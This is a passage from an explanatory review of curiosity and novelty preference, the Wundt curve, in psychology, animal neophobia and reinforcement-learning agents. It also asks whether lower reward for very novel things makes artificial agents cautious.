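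If the first few exposures teach almost nothing and understanding comes later, as with the calculus lecture, the newest item may be a poor choice even when it is certain to return. Dubey and Griffiths discuss an earlier account by Son and Sethi (2006), in which the shape of the learning curve determines whether novelty or moderate complexity is the better choice. They think the shape of the curve and the chance that an item will return probably both play a part.

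They tested the theory with trivia questions. People rated how curious they were about each of 40 questions and how confident they were of the answer, and curiosity was highest at middling confidence. They then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Before this second round, they learned how the experimenters would pick ten questions for a paid quiz. One group heard that questions they felt confident about were more likely to come up, and the other group heard that every question was equally likely. Among the 253 people in the analysis, the first group mostly revealed answers at middling confidence. In the second group, the less confident people were, the more often they chose to see the answer.

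In another experiment, 209 people practised three games in which they had to discover a sequence of one, three or six key presses. They had 30 guesses to divide among the games before a bonus round.

| Condition | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief trial of each game first | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| Longer trial first | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Brief trial, with the hard game likely in the bonus round | 4 | 9 | 16 |

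The figures are approximate average numbers of guesses. People favoured the medium game when the trial was short and each game was equally likely to be the one that paid. They shifted towards the hard game when they had more experience, or when it had an 80% chance of paying.

These experiments are good evidence that the inverted U can appear or disappear while the material stays the same. They provide less evidence about noise, because every question had an answer and every sequence could be found. The bonuses also make it hard to separate curiosity from sensible preparation for a test. Dubey and Griffiths define curiosity broadly enough to include both, but most designers of curious agents want a reward that works when no test is expected.

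### An inverted U from changes in belief

The strangest items are worth little in Dubey and Griffiths's model because they are unlikely to appear again, and in Yanagisawa and Honda's because the observer doesn't believe them. The second model gets its inverted U from a flat background of noise, which makes a very odd observation look like the result of chance.

The noise is a small constant, ε (epsilon), added to the probability of every observation. Yanagisawa and Honda justify it by the fact that neurons fire now and then without any stimulus, so a very odd signal may mean nothing. The updated belief then becomes a mixture of the belief the observer would have formed by trusting the observation and the belief it held before. The share that stays with the old belief is

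ε / (e(δ) + ε), where e(δ) = exp(−δ² / 2(σₚ² + σₗ²))

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, σₚ² is the uncertainty of the prior belief, and σₗ² is the uncertainty of the observation. In one of their examples, σₚ² is 10, σₗ² is 1 and ε is 0.001. An error of 5 then leaves 0.3% of the weight on the old belief, an error of 10 leaves 9%, and an error of 15 leaves 97%. The two parts have equal weight at an error of about 12.3. Beyond that point the observer mostly disregards what it saw, and the information gain shrinks towards zero.

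Yanagisawa and Honda distinguish two kinds of gain, one from recognising what caused an observation and one expected from revising beliefs afterwards. Both rise and then fall as surprise increases, but the first peaks at a lower level of surprise. Between the two peaks, an observer can't increase both at once. Yanagisawa and Honda suggest that people alternate, seeking novelty to raise surprise and then evidence to lower it. They label the low end of the combined curve boredom and the high end confusion.

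The model also offers a reason why observers might prefer different levels of novelty, which designers usually set by hand. Greater uncertainty in either the prior belief or the observation moves the peaks towards larger errors. An observer with an uncertain prior belief and precise observations has the most to gain, and can explore a wide range of errors without much surprise.

The inverted U depends entirely on ε, and an observer built on this assumption can't learn from a single observation that is both extremely strange and true, such as its first sight of an unknown animal. The curve leads to the same mistake with the hard source, though for a different reason. Yanagisawa and Honda didn't test their theory on an agent that has to choose what to explore.

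### Which reward suits which environment

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues ran such agents in simulated mazes of 100 locations arranged in rooms and corridors. Some mazes had a sink, a room with many one-way passages leading in; some had a source, with many leading out; and others had a random room, where an action could take the agent to any neighbouring location. The agents built a map as they went and used it to plan. Six groups of agents each sought a different intrinsic reward.

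| Reward | What earned it | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | Arriving at rarely visited locations | Covered the maze most evenly |
| Surprise | Moves with unlikely results | Explored well at first, then lingered in the random room |
| Information gain | Moves that changed the agent's map | Usually found the most locations and drew the best map |
| Empowerment | Locations offering many predictable options | Stayed in regions they already knew |
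| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely results and varied actions | Fell between the surprise seekers and random agents |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | Rare locations that are hard to reach from elsewhere | Resembled the novelty seekers but took longer to settle |

The surprise seekers had a form of the noisy-television problem. Once an agent knows the maze, a predictable move no longer surprises it. A move in the random room, with four equally likely results, still yields an average surprise of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the agent keeps coming back. Agents rewarded for information gain avoid this because their reward falls to zero everywhere once their map is accurate, after which they wander at random.

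The novelty seekers also escaped, although their reward had no falling arm, because the random room contained only 16 locations and all of them soon became familiar. This method would do worse with a real television, since every frame of static is a new picture and a count of exact pictures would never mark it as familiar.

No reward was best in every maze. In mazes with a sink, novelty seekers discovered locations fastest, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and kept falling into the sink. In mazes with a source, agents needed repeated visits to learn the map, and novelty seekers avoided those visits. Agents that tried every action also did better in heavily branched mazes, where novelty seekers could miss whole branches.

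Across 135 types of maze, a blend of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure, both with equal weights and with three quarters of the weight on information gain. Gruaz and colleagues then hid an external reward in the mazes. Information gain was best for finding a reward that was there from the start, or for reaching one whose location the agent was told later. Novelty was best for finding one that appeared late and unannounced.

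None of the six rewards is a Wundt curve, so the study doesn't show how one would compare. The empowerment reward came closest to having a falling arm, because agents estimated it to be low in regions they didn't know, and the agents that used it explored poorly. The study does show that an agent can explore well around a source of noise without a falling arm if its reward tracks changes in its own model. The agents had perfect memory and efficient planning, and Gruaz and colleagues leave the question of how the results would change for more limited agents to later work.

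### Middling difficulty in the training of language models

Some recent methods for training language models also reward a middle range. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model both invents programming tasks and tries to solve them. Inventing a task earns 1 − s, where s is the average success rate on it, but a task the model always or never solves earns nothing. In *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model writes questions for another. A question earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer.

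The two formulas peak in different places. In *Absolute Zero*, a task that the model solves one time in eight earns 0.875, more than a task it solves half the time. In *R-Zero*, the reward is greatest when half the answers agree. The lowest reward in either formula is zero, which *Absolute Zero* gives to a task the model never solves and *R-Zero* gives to a question that always gets the same answer. The reason is similar to the one behind learning progress. These models learn by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so a task with only one kind of result gives them nothing to compare.

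Both formulas measure difficulty, not novelty. A model may keep solving only half the problems of a familiar type, and may easily solve problems of a type it has never seen. *R-Zero* separately penalizes questions that resemble others in the same batch. Its measure of difficulty also has a weakness similar to the curve's problem with the coin, because a question with no definite answer can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only programs that give the same output every time.

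## In people and animals, is dislike of the very new fear or confusion?

A person or animal might avoid something very new because it is confusing or because it might be dangerous. Experiments on people mostly support confusion, while experiments on mice and fish mostly support fear. But the situations were very different, since the people looked at harmless pictures or sentences and the animals had to decide how close to go. It also isn't certain that liking always falls at high novelty, as it does on the Wundt curve.

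### Infants and disappearing toys

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured when infants aged seven and eight months stopped watching a screen. In the first experiment, 42 infants saw a patterned box open and close repeatedly. The box sometimes contained a toy, with a probability that varied between displays. Each display ended when the infant had looked away for one second, or after one minute.

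A statistical model calculated the probability of each new event from counts of what the infant had seen so far. If the toy has been there ten times in a row, the model gives a probability of 11/12 that it will be there again and 1/12 that it will be missing. Kidd and colleagues defined an event's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability, so another appearance has a complexity of 0.13 bits and a disappearance 3.6 bits. Infants were least likely to look away from events with a complexity of about 1.25 bits, which the model gave a probability of roughly 42%. They looked away more often from events that were much more predictable or much more surprising.

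The effect was small in this experiment. The chance of looking away rose by a factor of 1.05 for each unit of squared distance from average complexity, with distance measured in standard deviations (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched objects pop out of three boxes, and the factor was 1.31. It was 1.43 when the model predicted each event from the one just before it.

The curve was steeper on the simple side. With the coefficients behind the 1.31 figure, an event one standard deviation simpler than average raised the chance of looking away by about 62%, while an event one standard deviation more complex raised it by 5%. At two standard deviations above average, the increase was about 90%. The infants' attention therefore began to fall at a level well above average complexity.

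Fear is an unlikely explanation, since the infants were sitting on a parent's lap and watching familiar objects such as balls and cookies. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting effort on events they already know or can't understand. Looking away measures attention, so the experiments are evidence that interest falls at high complexity, but they don't establish whether the infants found anything unpleasant.

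If confusion limits how much complexity people like, that limit should rise as they learn. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports a shift in that direction. The evidence on age is less clear. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a scene affected how long older infants looked at it, but not how long younger infants or toddlers did.

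### Chairs, snowflakes and the case against the curve

Studies of adult taste disagree about whether there is a curve. Hung and Chen (2012), in *Effects of Novelty and Its Dimensions on Aesthetic Preference in Product Design*, asked 60 undergraduates to sort photographs of 88 chairs into nine groups from typical to unique, and again from ugly to beautiful. A straight line relating novelty to beauty accounted for 1% of the variation between chairs, while an inverted U accounted for 18.3%.

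The most beautiful chairs were moderately novel, but so were some of the ugliest. Novelty explained less than a fifth of the variation in beauty. Among the very unusual chairs, the students disliked those that imitated something else, such as a high-heeled shoe, and liked some with an abstract, one-piece shape.

Hung and Chen suspect that the curve is the product of two simpler preferences, one for typical things and one for novel things. For example, if a chair with a novelty of n on a nine-point scale has a typicality of 10 − n, the product is 9 for the most ordinary chair, 25 for one in the middle and 9 for the strangest. On this explanation, the strangest chairs score badly because they lack the typicality people like, and they need not frighten or confuse anyone.

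Martindale, Moore and Borkum (1990) ran seven experiments to test Berlyne's theory. The theory predicts the inverted U, and also that sources of arousal add up, so people should prefer simpler music when it is louder. It also predicts that collative properties such as complexity matter most. According to Hung and Chen, the experiments did not confirm the inverted U for complexity. Martindale and colleagues proposed instead that people prefer the most typical members of a category.

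Two other experiments on the theory found that preference mostly rose or fell steadily with the properties that influenced it. Background stimulation seemed to affect preference by distracting people, whereas Berlyne had assumed that it added to their arousal, as he did when explaining the rats in the noisy room.

Other studies have found several different shapes. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* lists inverted Us for music, random shapes and drawings of house fronts; steady rises for snowflakes and texture patterns; and an upright U for solid objects, where people liked the middle least. According to the review, much of the conflict comes from differences in the type, number and realism of the stimuli. Range matters too, because a set of mildly unusual objects may not include any unusual enough for liking to fall. Hung and Chen chose their chairs to cover a wide range, which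 may be why they found a curve where several earlier product studies had found a straight line.

### The same novelty can interest or confuse

Novelty alone may be a poor guide to how people react. The American psychologist Paul Silvia explains interest by two appraisals, or quick judgements, of an event. People judge whether it is new, complex or unexpected, and whether they can cope with it, which for a picture or a text means understanding it. Something new is interesting if it seems understandable and confusing if it does not. The textbook chapter *Knowledge Emotions* groups interest and confusion with surprise and awe, as emotions associated with learning, exploring and reflecting.

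On this theory, interest follows an inverted U when people feel less able to understand stranger things. If they still feel able to understand, interest can keep rising. The fall in interest therefore depends on how people judge their own ability to understand as well as on the stimulus, so two people with the same past exposure could respond differently.

Silvia tested the second appraisal in 2005 with an abstract poem. Readers who received a hint about its meaning felt more able to understand it and found it more interesting than those who read the same poem without the hint. Bianchi, Burro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about art in *Cognitive and Historical Information Can Spark Interest in Modern and Contemporary Art*. Hints and explanations don't make a poem or painting safer, so the increase in interest supports the confusion account.

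*Interest and Confusion* (Audrin and Coppin, 2022) compared reactions to metaphorical and literal sentences. Metaphors are a useful test because they can intrigue one reader and baffle another. Audrin and Coppin predicted that novelty, complexity and personal value would increase both interest and confusion, while a feeling of being able to cope would increase interest and reduce confusion. A study that measured only novelty couldn't distinguish the two emotions, because only the feeling of being able to cope should raise one and lower the other.

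*Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest* (Turner, 2006), a thesis that Silvia supervised, compared Silvia's theory with an older one in which interesting things must also seem pleasant. Participants rated their reactions to calming and disturbing paintings. Interest was unrelated to pleasantness, and people found the disturbing paintings highly interesting. This shows that a stimulus can have a negative hedonic value and still hold attention, which is a problem for agents that use a single number for hedonic value and interest. The result doesn't show that people approach real threats, because the paintings posed no danger.

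Confusion isn't always unpleasant either. Lee, Ashwell and colleagues (2025), in *Engaged and confused*, found that audiences of live and recorded contemporary dance could experience confusion as something the artist intended and become engaged through it, especially if they had enough experience of dance. When people recall being confused, they associate the feeling with both having too little information and exploring. A confused person may therefore stay and investigate, much as in Berlyne's specific exploration, rather than withdraw.

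### How mice approach a new object

Researchers who study neophobia usually let an animal approach something or keep away from it. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues filmed mice in a square arena with 60-centimetre sides. After each mouse had spent two sessions in the empty arena, they placed a new object, usually toy building blocks, near one corner and let the mouse explore for 25 minutes a day over at least four days.

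All 26 mice approached the object within the first ten minutes, at first with the nose towards it and the tail behind. Akiti and colleagues interpret this posture as risk assessment. Some mice later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, but others never did. These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with its time on the second day and at 0.66 with its time on the fourth.

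Another comparison separated the effect of an unfamiliar object from that of a familiar object in an unexpected place. Nine mice met a new object in the arena, and nine others met one they had already explored in their home cages for half an hour a day. Both groups began with the cautious posture, but the mice that knew the object soon dropped the posture and spent more time near the object. Surprise alone was apparently enough to make the mice check for risk, but they checked for longer when the object was also unfamiliar.

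The researchers then studied the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives the chemical messenger dopamine. They destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to this region in 17 mice and gave another 17 a sham operation. The mice without these neurons still began cautiously, but more of them went on to expose their tails, and as a group they spent more time near the object. In 15 other mice, the researchers measured dopamine release. Mice with stronger responses to the object spent less time near it and took longer to expose their tails, and three of the 15 never exposed them.

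Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to more than harm. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that it responded strongly to new cues, and also to rewarding, unpleasant and neutral events. The response to a cue faded with experience, at a rate that depended on what the cue predicted. In the ventral striatum, new cues produced no dopamine response until the mice had learned that a reward followed. This difference between the two regions may not always hold. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports that new stimuli raised dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and changed dopamine responses there to other stimuli the animals had already learned about.

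### A first guess about threat

Akiti and colleagues explain the behaviour with a reinforcement-learning model that learns about threat instead of reward. The mouse starts with a guess about how dangerous the object is, based on how intense or striking it looks. An animal that waited for injury before learning might not survive, so a default guess is useful even if it is usually wrong. Each harmless visit lowers the estimated threat at the object. The model also passes the estimate back to earlier moments, so the mouse comes to expect danger while still approaching.

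Suppose, in a simplified version with invented figures, that the mouse keeps visiting the object and comes to no harm. Each visit reduces the threat the mouse expects at the object by a tenth. Each visit also moves the threat the mouse expects on the way there a tenth of the distance towards the threat it expects at the object.

| Harmless visits | Threat at the object, first guess 1 | Threat expected on approach, first guess 1 | Threat expected on approach, first guess 0.5 |
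| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If a mouse stays away once the expected threat exceeds 0.3, the mouse with a first guess of 1 gives up after five visits. Its avoidance becomes permanent because it never makes the later visits that would have corrected its mistake. The mouse with a first guess of 0.5 never reaches the limit and ends up at ease with the object. In the full model, uncertainty about the threat also makes a mouse cautious at first, even when its guess is low.

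In this model, avoidance can grow as the object becomes more familiar. A Wundt curve with a habituating novelty detector predicts instead that a very new object will become more attractive at first, as its novelty wears off. Akiti and colleagues therefore argue that neophobia can come from learning about threat and needn't reflect an unusual sensitivity to novelty.

But their data don't rule out an explanation closer to Berlyne's. Akiti and colleagues also built a model in which the dopamine signal stands for salience, or how striking the object is. Salience encourages the mouse to investigate, and only too much of it causes avoidance. This model also produced varied behaviour like the mice's, without any estimate of threat. The word "threat" in the main model is an interpretation, because the object never did anything and the mice couldn't report what they expected.

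### Brave and timid mice

Shen and Dayan modeled the same 26 mice in more detail in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They classed 12 mice as brave, because these switched to confident visits, with the tail exposed, and later visited less. Five were intermediate and kept up their confident visits. Nine were timid and never switched to confident visits.

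The model mouse can stay in a safe place, visit the object cautiously or visit it confidently. It acts as if a predator might detect it, with a danger that rises the longer it stays at the object and resets when it leaves. A confident visit brings more information but makes escape less likely. The reward available for exploring is limited, and it falls while the mouse is at the object and slowly recovers while the mouse is away. The mouse therefore makes repeated short trips.

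Mice differ in what they believe at the start and in how readily they change those beliefs. Suppose two mice both expect a 30% chance of detection on a visit. The first holds this belief as weakly as if it rested on a single earlier visit, and the second as firmly as if it rested on 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is below 3% and the second's is still 27%. The model fitted timid mice best with rigid beliefs and a higher expected danger for long visits.

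Shen and Dayan also let the mice differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose a visit is worth 1 nine times in ten and −5 once in ten. Its average value is 0.4, so a mouse that considers all the outcomes should go. A mouse that considers only the worst fifth of outcomes gets an average of −2 and should stay away. The data couldn't separate this attitude from pessimism about danger. Differences in belief alone fitted the full range of behaviour equally well, but differences in risk attitude alone did not.

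The two models differ on why a timid mouse starts visiting less often. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse has come to expect more threat when it approaches. In Shen and Dayan's model, the mouse's estimate of the danger has fallen slightly, but the reward for exploring has fallen further, so a visit is no longer worth the risk. Shen and Dayan's explanation fits the fact that timid mice kept coming back at a lower rate, because the pool of exploration reward refills. It also implies that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, but the experiment was too short to check this.

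Eight of the nine mice that already knew the object behaved like brave mice. The model fitted to their behaviour had a lower expectation of danger and a smaller reward for exploring than the model fitted to brave mice that met a new object. Familiarity therefore seems to reduce both fear and curiosity, and a mouse's behaviour depends on which falls faster.

### Do animals respond to danger itself?

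An experiment with a harmless object can't show that neophobia tracks danger, but comparing animals from dangerous and safe places comes closer. In *A Model of the Mechanisms Underlying Exploratory Behaviour*, Gabora and Colgan (1990) put killifish from two lakes, only one of which contained their predators, in an unfamiliar laboratory environment. Activity in both groups rose to a peak and then fell, but fish from the safe lake peaked earlier and higher.

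This inverted U shows activity over time, not pleasure against novelty. If novelty declines as a fish explores, the early rise in activity corresponds to the falling arm of the Wundt curve, read from right to left. In Gabora and Colgan's model, one system drives exploration and another inhibits it. Changing only how quickly the inhibition faded reproduced all the differences between the groups. Two lakes can differ in many ways besides their predators, but Shen and Dayan also cite an experiment in which changing the predator experience of glowlight tetras, a small fish, changed how they inspected predators.

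An animal may not need to think about danger to hold back from new places. *Coping with Space Neophobia in Drosophila melanogaster* (2015) describes fruit flies that crossed a doorway into unfamiliar space only gradually, as mice do during a stage of exploration called "peep and hide". The paper leaves open whether neophobia involves cognition in either species. If the habit evolved because new places are often dangerous, it can protect an animal that has no idea what might happen to it.

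### Telling the two accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about when an animal or person holds back and what changes the response.

| Test | If the cause is confusion | If the cause is fear | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | After an attempt to make sense of the thing | Before contact | Infants looked away from events they were watching; mice took up a cautious posture on the way to the object |
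| Effect of harmless exposure | It weakens if exposure brings understanding | It weakens if the animal keeps visiting | Most mice relaxed, but nine of 26 never made a confident visit |
| Effect of an explanation | It weakens | Little change, unless the explanation concerns safety | A hint made a poem more interesting |
| Effect of experience with predators | Little change | The response changes | Killifish and tetras behaved differently |

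Timing is the weakest of these tests because a mouse can see an object from across the arena and could be confused by it before going near. Still, the mice had probably settled on how they would retreat before they reached the object. When a program divided their movements into short units, one kind of cautious approach led straight to one kind of cautious retreat about 71% of the time. Destroying the dopamine neurons made both units rarer but left the link between them intact.

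Repeated exposure rarely shows whether an animal dislikes a new thing out of fear or confusion, because the animal usually learns what the thing is and whether it is safe at the same time. Television static would be a better test, because harmless exposure should reduce fear of it but not confusion. A well-understood danger, such as a familiar predator, would still cause fear after the confusion had gone.

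The last two rows are the most informative because they involve changing either comprehension or danger while keeping the other roughly the same. Both changes had an effect, but in different species and on different measures, and none of these experiments varied both in the same subjects. The simplest reading is that both mechanisms exist and the situation determines which one matters. Confusion would matter more for an infant on a parent's lap, who has little to fear from a toy, and fear would matter more for a mouse that might be eaten on its way to a plastic brick.

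### Can one curve stand for both?

The Wundt curve can summarise the effects of either fear or confusion if its peak can move. A hint about a poem raises the preferred level of novelty, and a history of predators may lower it. If an experimenter records only how often people or animals choose things of different novelty, fear and confusion can produce the same decline in choices at high novelty.

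The curve accounts less well for an animal that approaches a new object while staying wary of it, as every mouse in the arena did. A single hedonic value can determine whether an agent approaches, but not how cautiously. Both mouse models need at least two quantities for that, one for the threat and another for how uncertain the threat is or how rewarding the object might be.

The mechanisms also differ in how the animal would respond to harm. Suppose the toy in the arena began shocking the mouse on every visit. In both models, the threat would rise and the mouse would visit less often. With a Wundt curve and a habituating novelty detector, the shock would instead become more rewarding over the first few visits, like any other very new event.

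## Does the falling arm make an artificial agent cautious?

The falling arm can act as a form of caution, but only under conditions that the curve itself doesn't supply. Caution means holding back from a situation, before trying it, because it might do harm. An agent whose only safeguard is a lower reward for very new things will behave this way if all of the following are true:

1. The agent scores the novelty of an option before making contact with it.
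2. In the agent's world, very new things are more often harmful than moderately new ones.
3. The penalty is large enough to outweigh the other rewards on offer.
4. The penalty lasts until the agent has evidence that the option is safe.

If one of these conditions fails, the agent may still back away from strange things, but it won't reliably back away from dangerous ones.

### A lethal option that looks fairly ordinary

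An example shows why the link between novelty and harm matters. Suppose a garden robot has the curve from Motz's simulation, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and must cross either a pond or a picnic blanket. Duckweed covers the pond and makes it look rather like a lawn, so its novelty is only 0.5, but the robot would sink. The blanket is harmless, but its pattern is unlike anything the robot has seen.

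| Option | Novelty | Hedonic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pond (lethal) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Blanket (harmless), at first sight | 0.95 | −0.14 |
| Blanket, after exposure has halved its novelty | 0.475 | 0.80 |

The robot drives into the pond. A robot that chose at random would have survived half the time, so in this garden the curve is worse than having no preference. The hedonic function receives only a novelty score, which does not measure the depth of the water.

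If the pond scored 0.95 instead, the robot would keep away and appear cautious. But if its detector habituates, watching the pond from the lawn could halve the pond's novelty and raise its value to 0.80, as happened with the blanket. The robot would then drive in, although it had learned only what the pond looks like and not how water would affect it.

### When the warning arrives

A robot that measures novelty from camera images can score a frozen pond from ten metres away, while it still has time to stop. Prediction error can be calculated only after the robot acts, because the program has to compare the result with its prediction. A robot that measures novelty this way therefore registers the ice as novel only after it has started to slide.

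Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid a penalized action before repeating it, but this doesn't help if the first attempt is fatal. If untried actions start with an estimated value of zero, as they did for Merrick's crab robot, the agent can also prefer a dangerous action it hasn't tried to one that it has learned brings a small penalty.

An experiment with a different warning signal showed a similar delay. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent playing the video game CoinRun could ask a mentor for help when it was unsure which action to take. Asking improved its performance in an unfamiliar version of the game, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent could make a mistake before it started asking repeatedly. The paper argues that a good strategy should recognise an anomaly immediately, because waiting for a mistake can be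 risky and harmful.

### What the penalty has to outweigh

The penalty in Motz's simulation cannot exceed 0.2, and the reward for a completely new event stays slightly above zero for Merrick's game characters. These values suit agents that choose pictures or practise crafts. If the same agents could also earn an external reward of 1 for fetching something, they would approach even the strangest object to earn that reward.

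A designer who wants safety can instead calculate how large the penalty must be to outweigh the rewards. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for driving agents. The program treats a safety violation as the end of the journey and gives it a large negative value. The paper assumes that once a car is on an unsafe course, a violation follows within a limited number of steps. It then sets the penalty large enough that every journey ending in a violation is worth less than every safe one.

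Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.9, and the violation comes after five steps. The car could collect as much as 4.10 before the violation, and the discount reduces the penalty to 59% of its size. To outweigh those rewards, the penalty must be greater than about 6.9, or nearly 35 times the largest penalty in Motz's simulation. The penalty also applies to the violation itself, however familiar the road is.

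Penalties for unfamiliarity can be large too. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data without trying anything out. The program reduces the reward for any combination of situation and action that is far from the data. If U is the score for unfamiliarity and λ sets the overall strength, the penalty for a positive U is

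λ × (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) × U

This gives 1.25λ when U is 1, 6.8λ when U is 4 and 16.7λ when U is 9. The penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh any fixed reward. The program calculates it before anyone carries out the action, and the recorded data don't change, so repeating the calculation doesn't reduce the penalty.

This rule meets the conditions on timing, size and duration better than the Wundt curve does. It still depends on the assumption that unfamiliar actions are the risky ones. If the records contain many examples of a harmful treatment, that treatment is familiar and gets no penalty for novelty, so only the ordinary reward can discourage it.

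### The "Cautious Curiosity" agent

Merrick described low interest in very new things as a kind of caution. In *Cautious Curiosity*, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023) named an agent after this caution. They wanted a program that would play *Super Mario Bros.* like an average person, so that game developers could use it to test their levels.

Their starting point was the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues had introduced in 2017. The module turns each image of the game into a list of features and predicts the features of the next image from the present ones and the chosen action. The squared prediction error, P, becomes the curiosity reward, so the reward always rises with surprise. Zhou and colleagues replaced this rule with an inverted V:

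- If P is below a threshold ψ (psi), the reward is ηP.
- If P is above the threshold, the reward is 2ψ − ηP.

The constant η (eta) sets the scale. When η is 1, the reward peaks at P = ψ, falls to zero at twice the threshold, and then becomes negative with no lower limit. A large enough surprise could therefore cancel any other reward.

The researchers trained their agent for 50 episodes on the first level of the game, using the curiosity reward together with frequent rewards from the game itself. They compared it with an ICM agent, an agent trained with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm A3C and no curiosity reward, a program that pressed buttons at random, and three human players of average skill. They also paid 100 people to watch three one-minute videos of each kind of player and rate how human the player seemed from 0 to 10.

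| Player | Average time to finish | Average mistakes | Median rating of each video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious Curiosity | 65 | 4 | 7, 7, 7 |
| ICM | 58.3 | 1 | 5, 6, 4.5 |
| A3C | 60 | 1.33 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Human | 96 | 3.67 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Random | Did not finish within the limit of 400 | Not given | 3, 4, 3 |

The new agent was slower than the ICM agent and made four times as many mistakes, often jumping into pipes and bricks. It also tended to stay on the ground, where walking enemies called Goombas were more likely to hit it, while the ICM agent often travelled along the top of the scenery. Zhou and colleagues think their reward made the agent favour familiar places, and the area above the bricks was less familiar to it. If they are right, the agent, like the garden robot, chose the more dangerous route because it was more familiar.

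The ratings don't measure caution either, because an agent can seem more human partly by making mistakes. When viewers explained why they thought a player was human, 59 of the 133 reasons the researchers counted were about mistakes the player had made. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between their agent and the human players (p = 0.16) or between their agent and the A3C agent (p = 0.16). The type of player accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

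### A threshold that only grows

The formula for the threshold gives another reason to doubt that the penalty protected Mario. At each step, the program adds the squared difference between the features of the latest image and those of the one before:

ψ now = ψ before + (change in features)²

A square can't be negative, so the threshold never falls. The next table uses invented figures. The threshold starts at 1, each new image adds 1 to it, η is 1, and the agent meets a surprise with a prediction error of 8.

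| Images added | Threshold | Reward for an error of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 | 101 | 8 |

The same surprise goes from a heavy penalty to the full ICM reward within eight images. After that, the falling arm affects only errors larger than the sum of all the changes so far. An image of Mario being hit by an enemy raises the threshold in the same way as an image of an empty field, so a rising threshold isn't evidence of safety.

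Zhou and colleagues give the threshold a starting value but don't describe resetting it when a new game begins. If the program does reset it, the penalty would return briefly at the start of each game. If it doesn't, the penalty would mostly disappear near the start of training. Either way, the agent would spend most of its time learning from almost the same curiosity reward as the ICM agent, which makes it harder to attribute its preference for the ground to the falling arm. The averages also seem to come from about three runs per player, so chance differences in training could explain the preference.

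Zhou and colleagues then tried the agent on the game's next three levels, where it didn't avoid obstacles or enemies and died near the start. A cautious player would slow down on an unfamiliar level. The failure is limited evidence about the reward, because they don't report how the other agents did on those levels, and 50 episodes on a single level are little preparation for a different one. It does illustrate that a reward changes behaviour only through learning. Once training stops, an agent follows the policy it has, and no new penalty makes it more cautious in unfamiliar places.

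### Small steps into the unknown

The Wundt curve is most plausible as a safeguard in worlds where danger grows with distance from the agent's experience. Suppose a robot has learned to drive on gentle slopes. A slightly steeper slope is slightly riskier, and a cliff is fatal. A robot that always seeks the greatest novelty heads for the cliff. One with a Wundt curve tries the slightly steeper slope, gets used to it, and moves on to the next. Its known territory expands in small steps, and it has time to learn from each one.

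The falling arm can make an agent much safer than one that always seeks the most novelty. Suppose moderately new things do serious harm 5% of the time and extremely new things 20% of the time. After 20 choices, an agent that always picks the extremely new has a 99% chance of having been harmed, compared with 64% for one that always picks the moderately new. But 64% is still high. An agent that stayed with harmless familiar things would have avoided the risk altogether, but the rising arm of the curve rewards moderate novelty more than familiarity.

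Taking small steps also doesn't keep the robot from going too far. If it has mastered slopes of 10 degrees, prefers increases of 5 degrees, and tips over at 32 degrees, it will try 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees safely and then tip over at 35. A wobble at 30 degrees could prevent the fall only if some other part of the robot's design made it turn back when it wobbled. A reward based on novelty makes a moderately unfamiliar wobble attractive to the robot.

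The program in García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) begins with a controller that is safe but not very good, such as one that can park a simulated car. It copies the controller's behaviour and stores examples of situations and the actions taken in them. It treats a new situation as known if it is close enough to a stored one, and as risky otherwise. The program then makes small random changes to its actions to look for improvements. Whenever it reaches a risky situation, the original controller takes over until the program is back in a known one.

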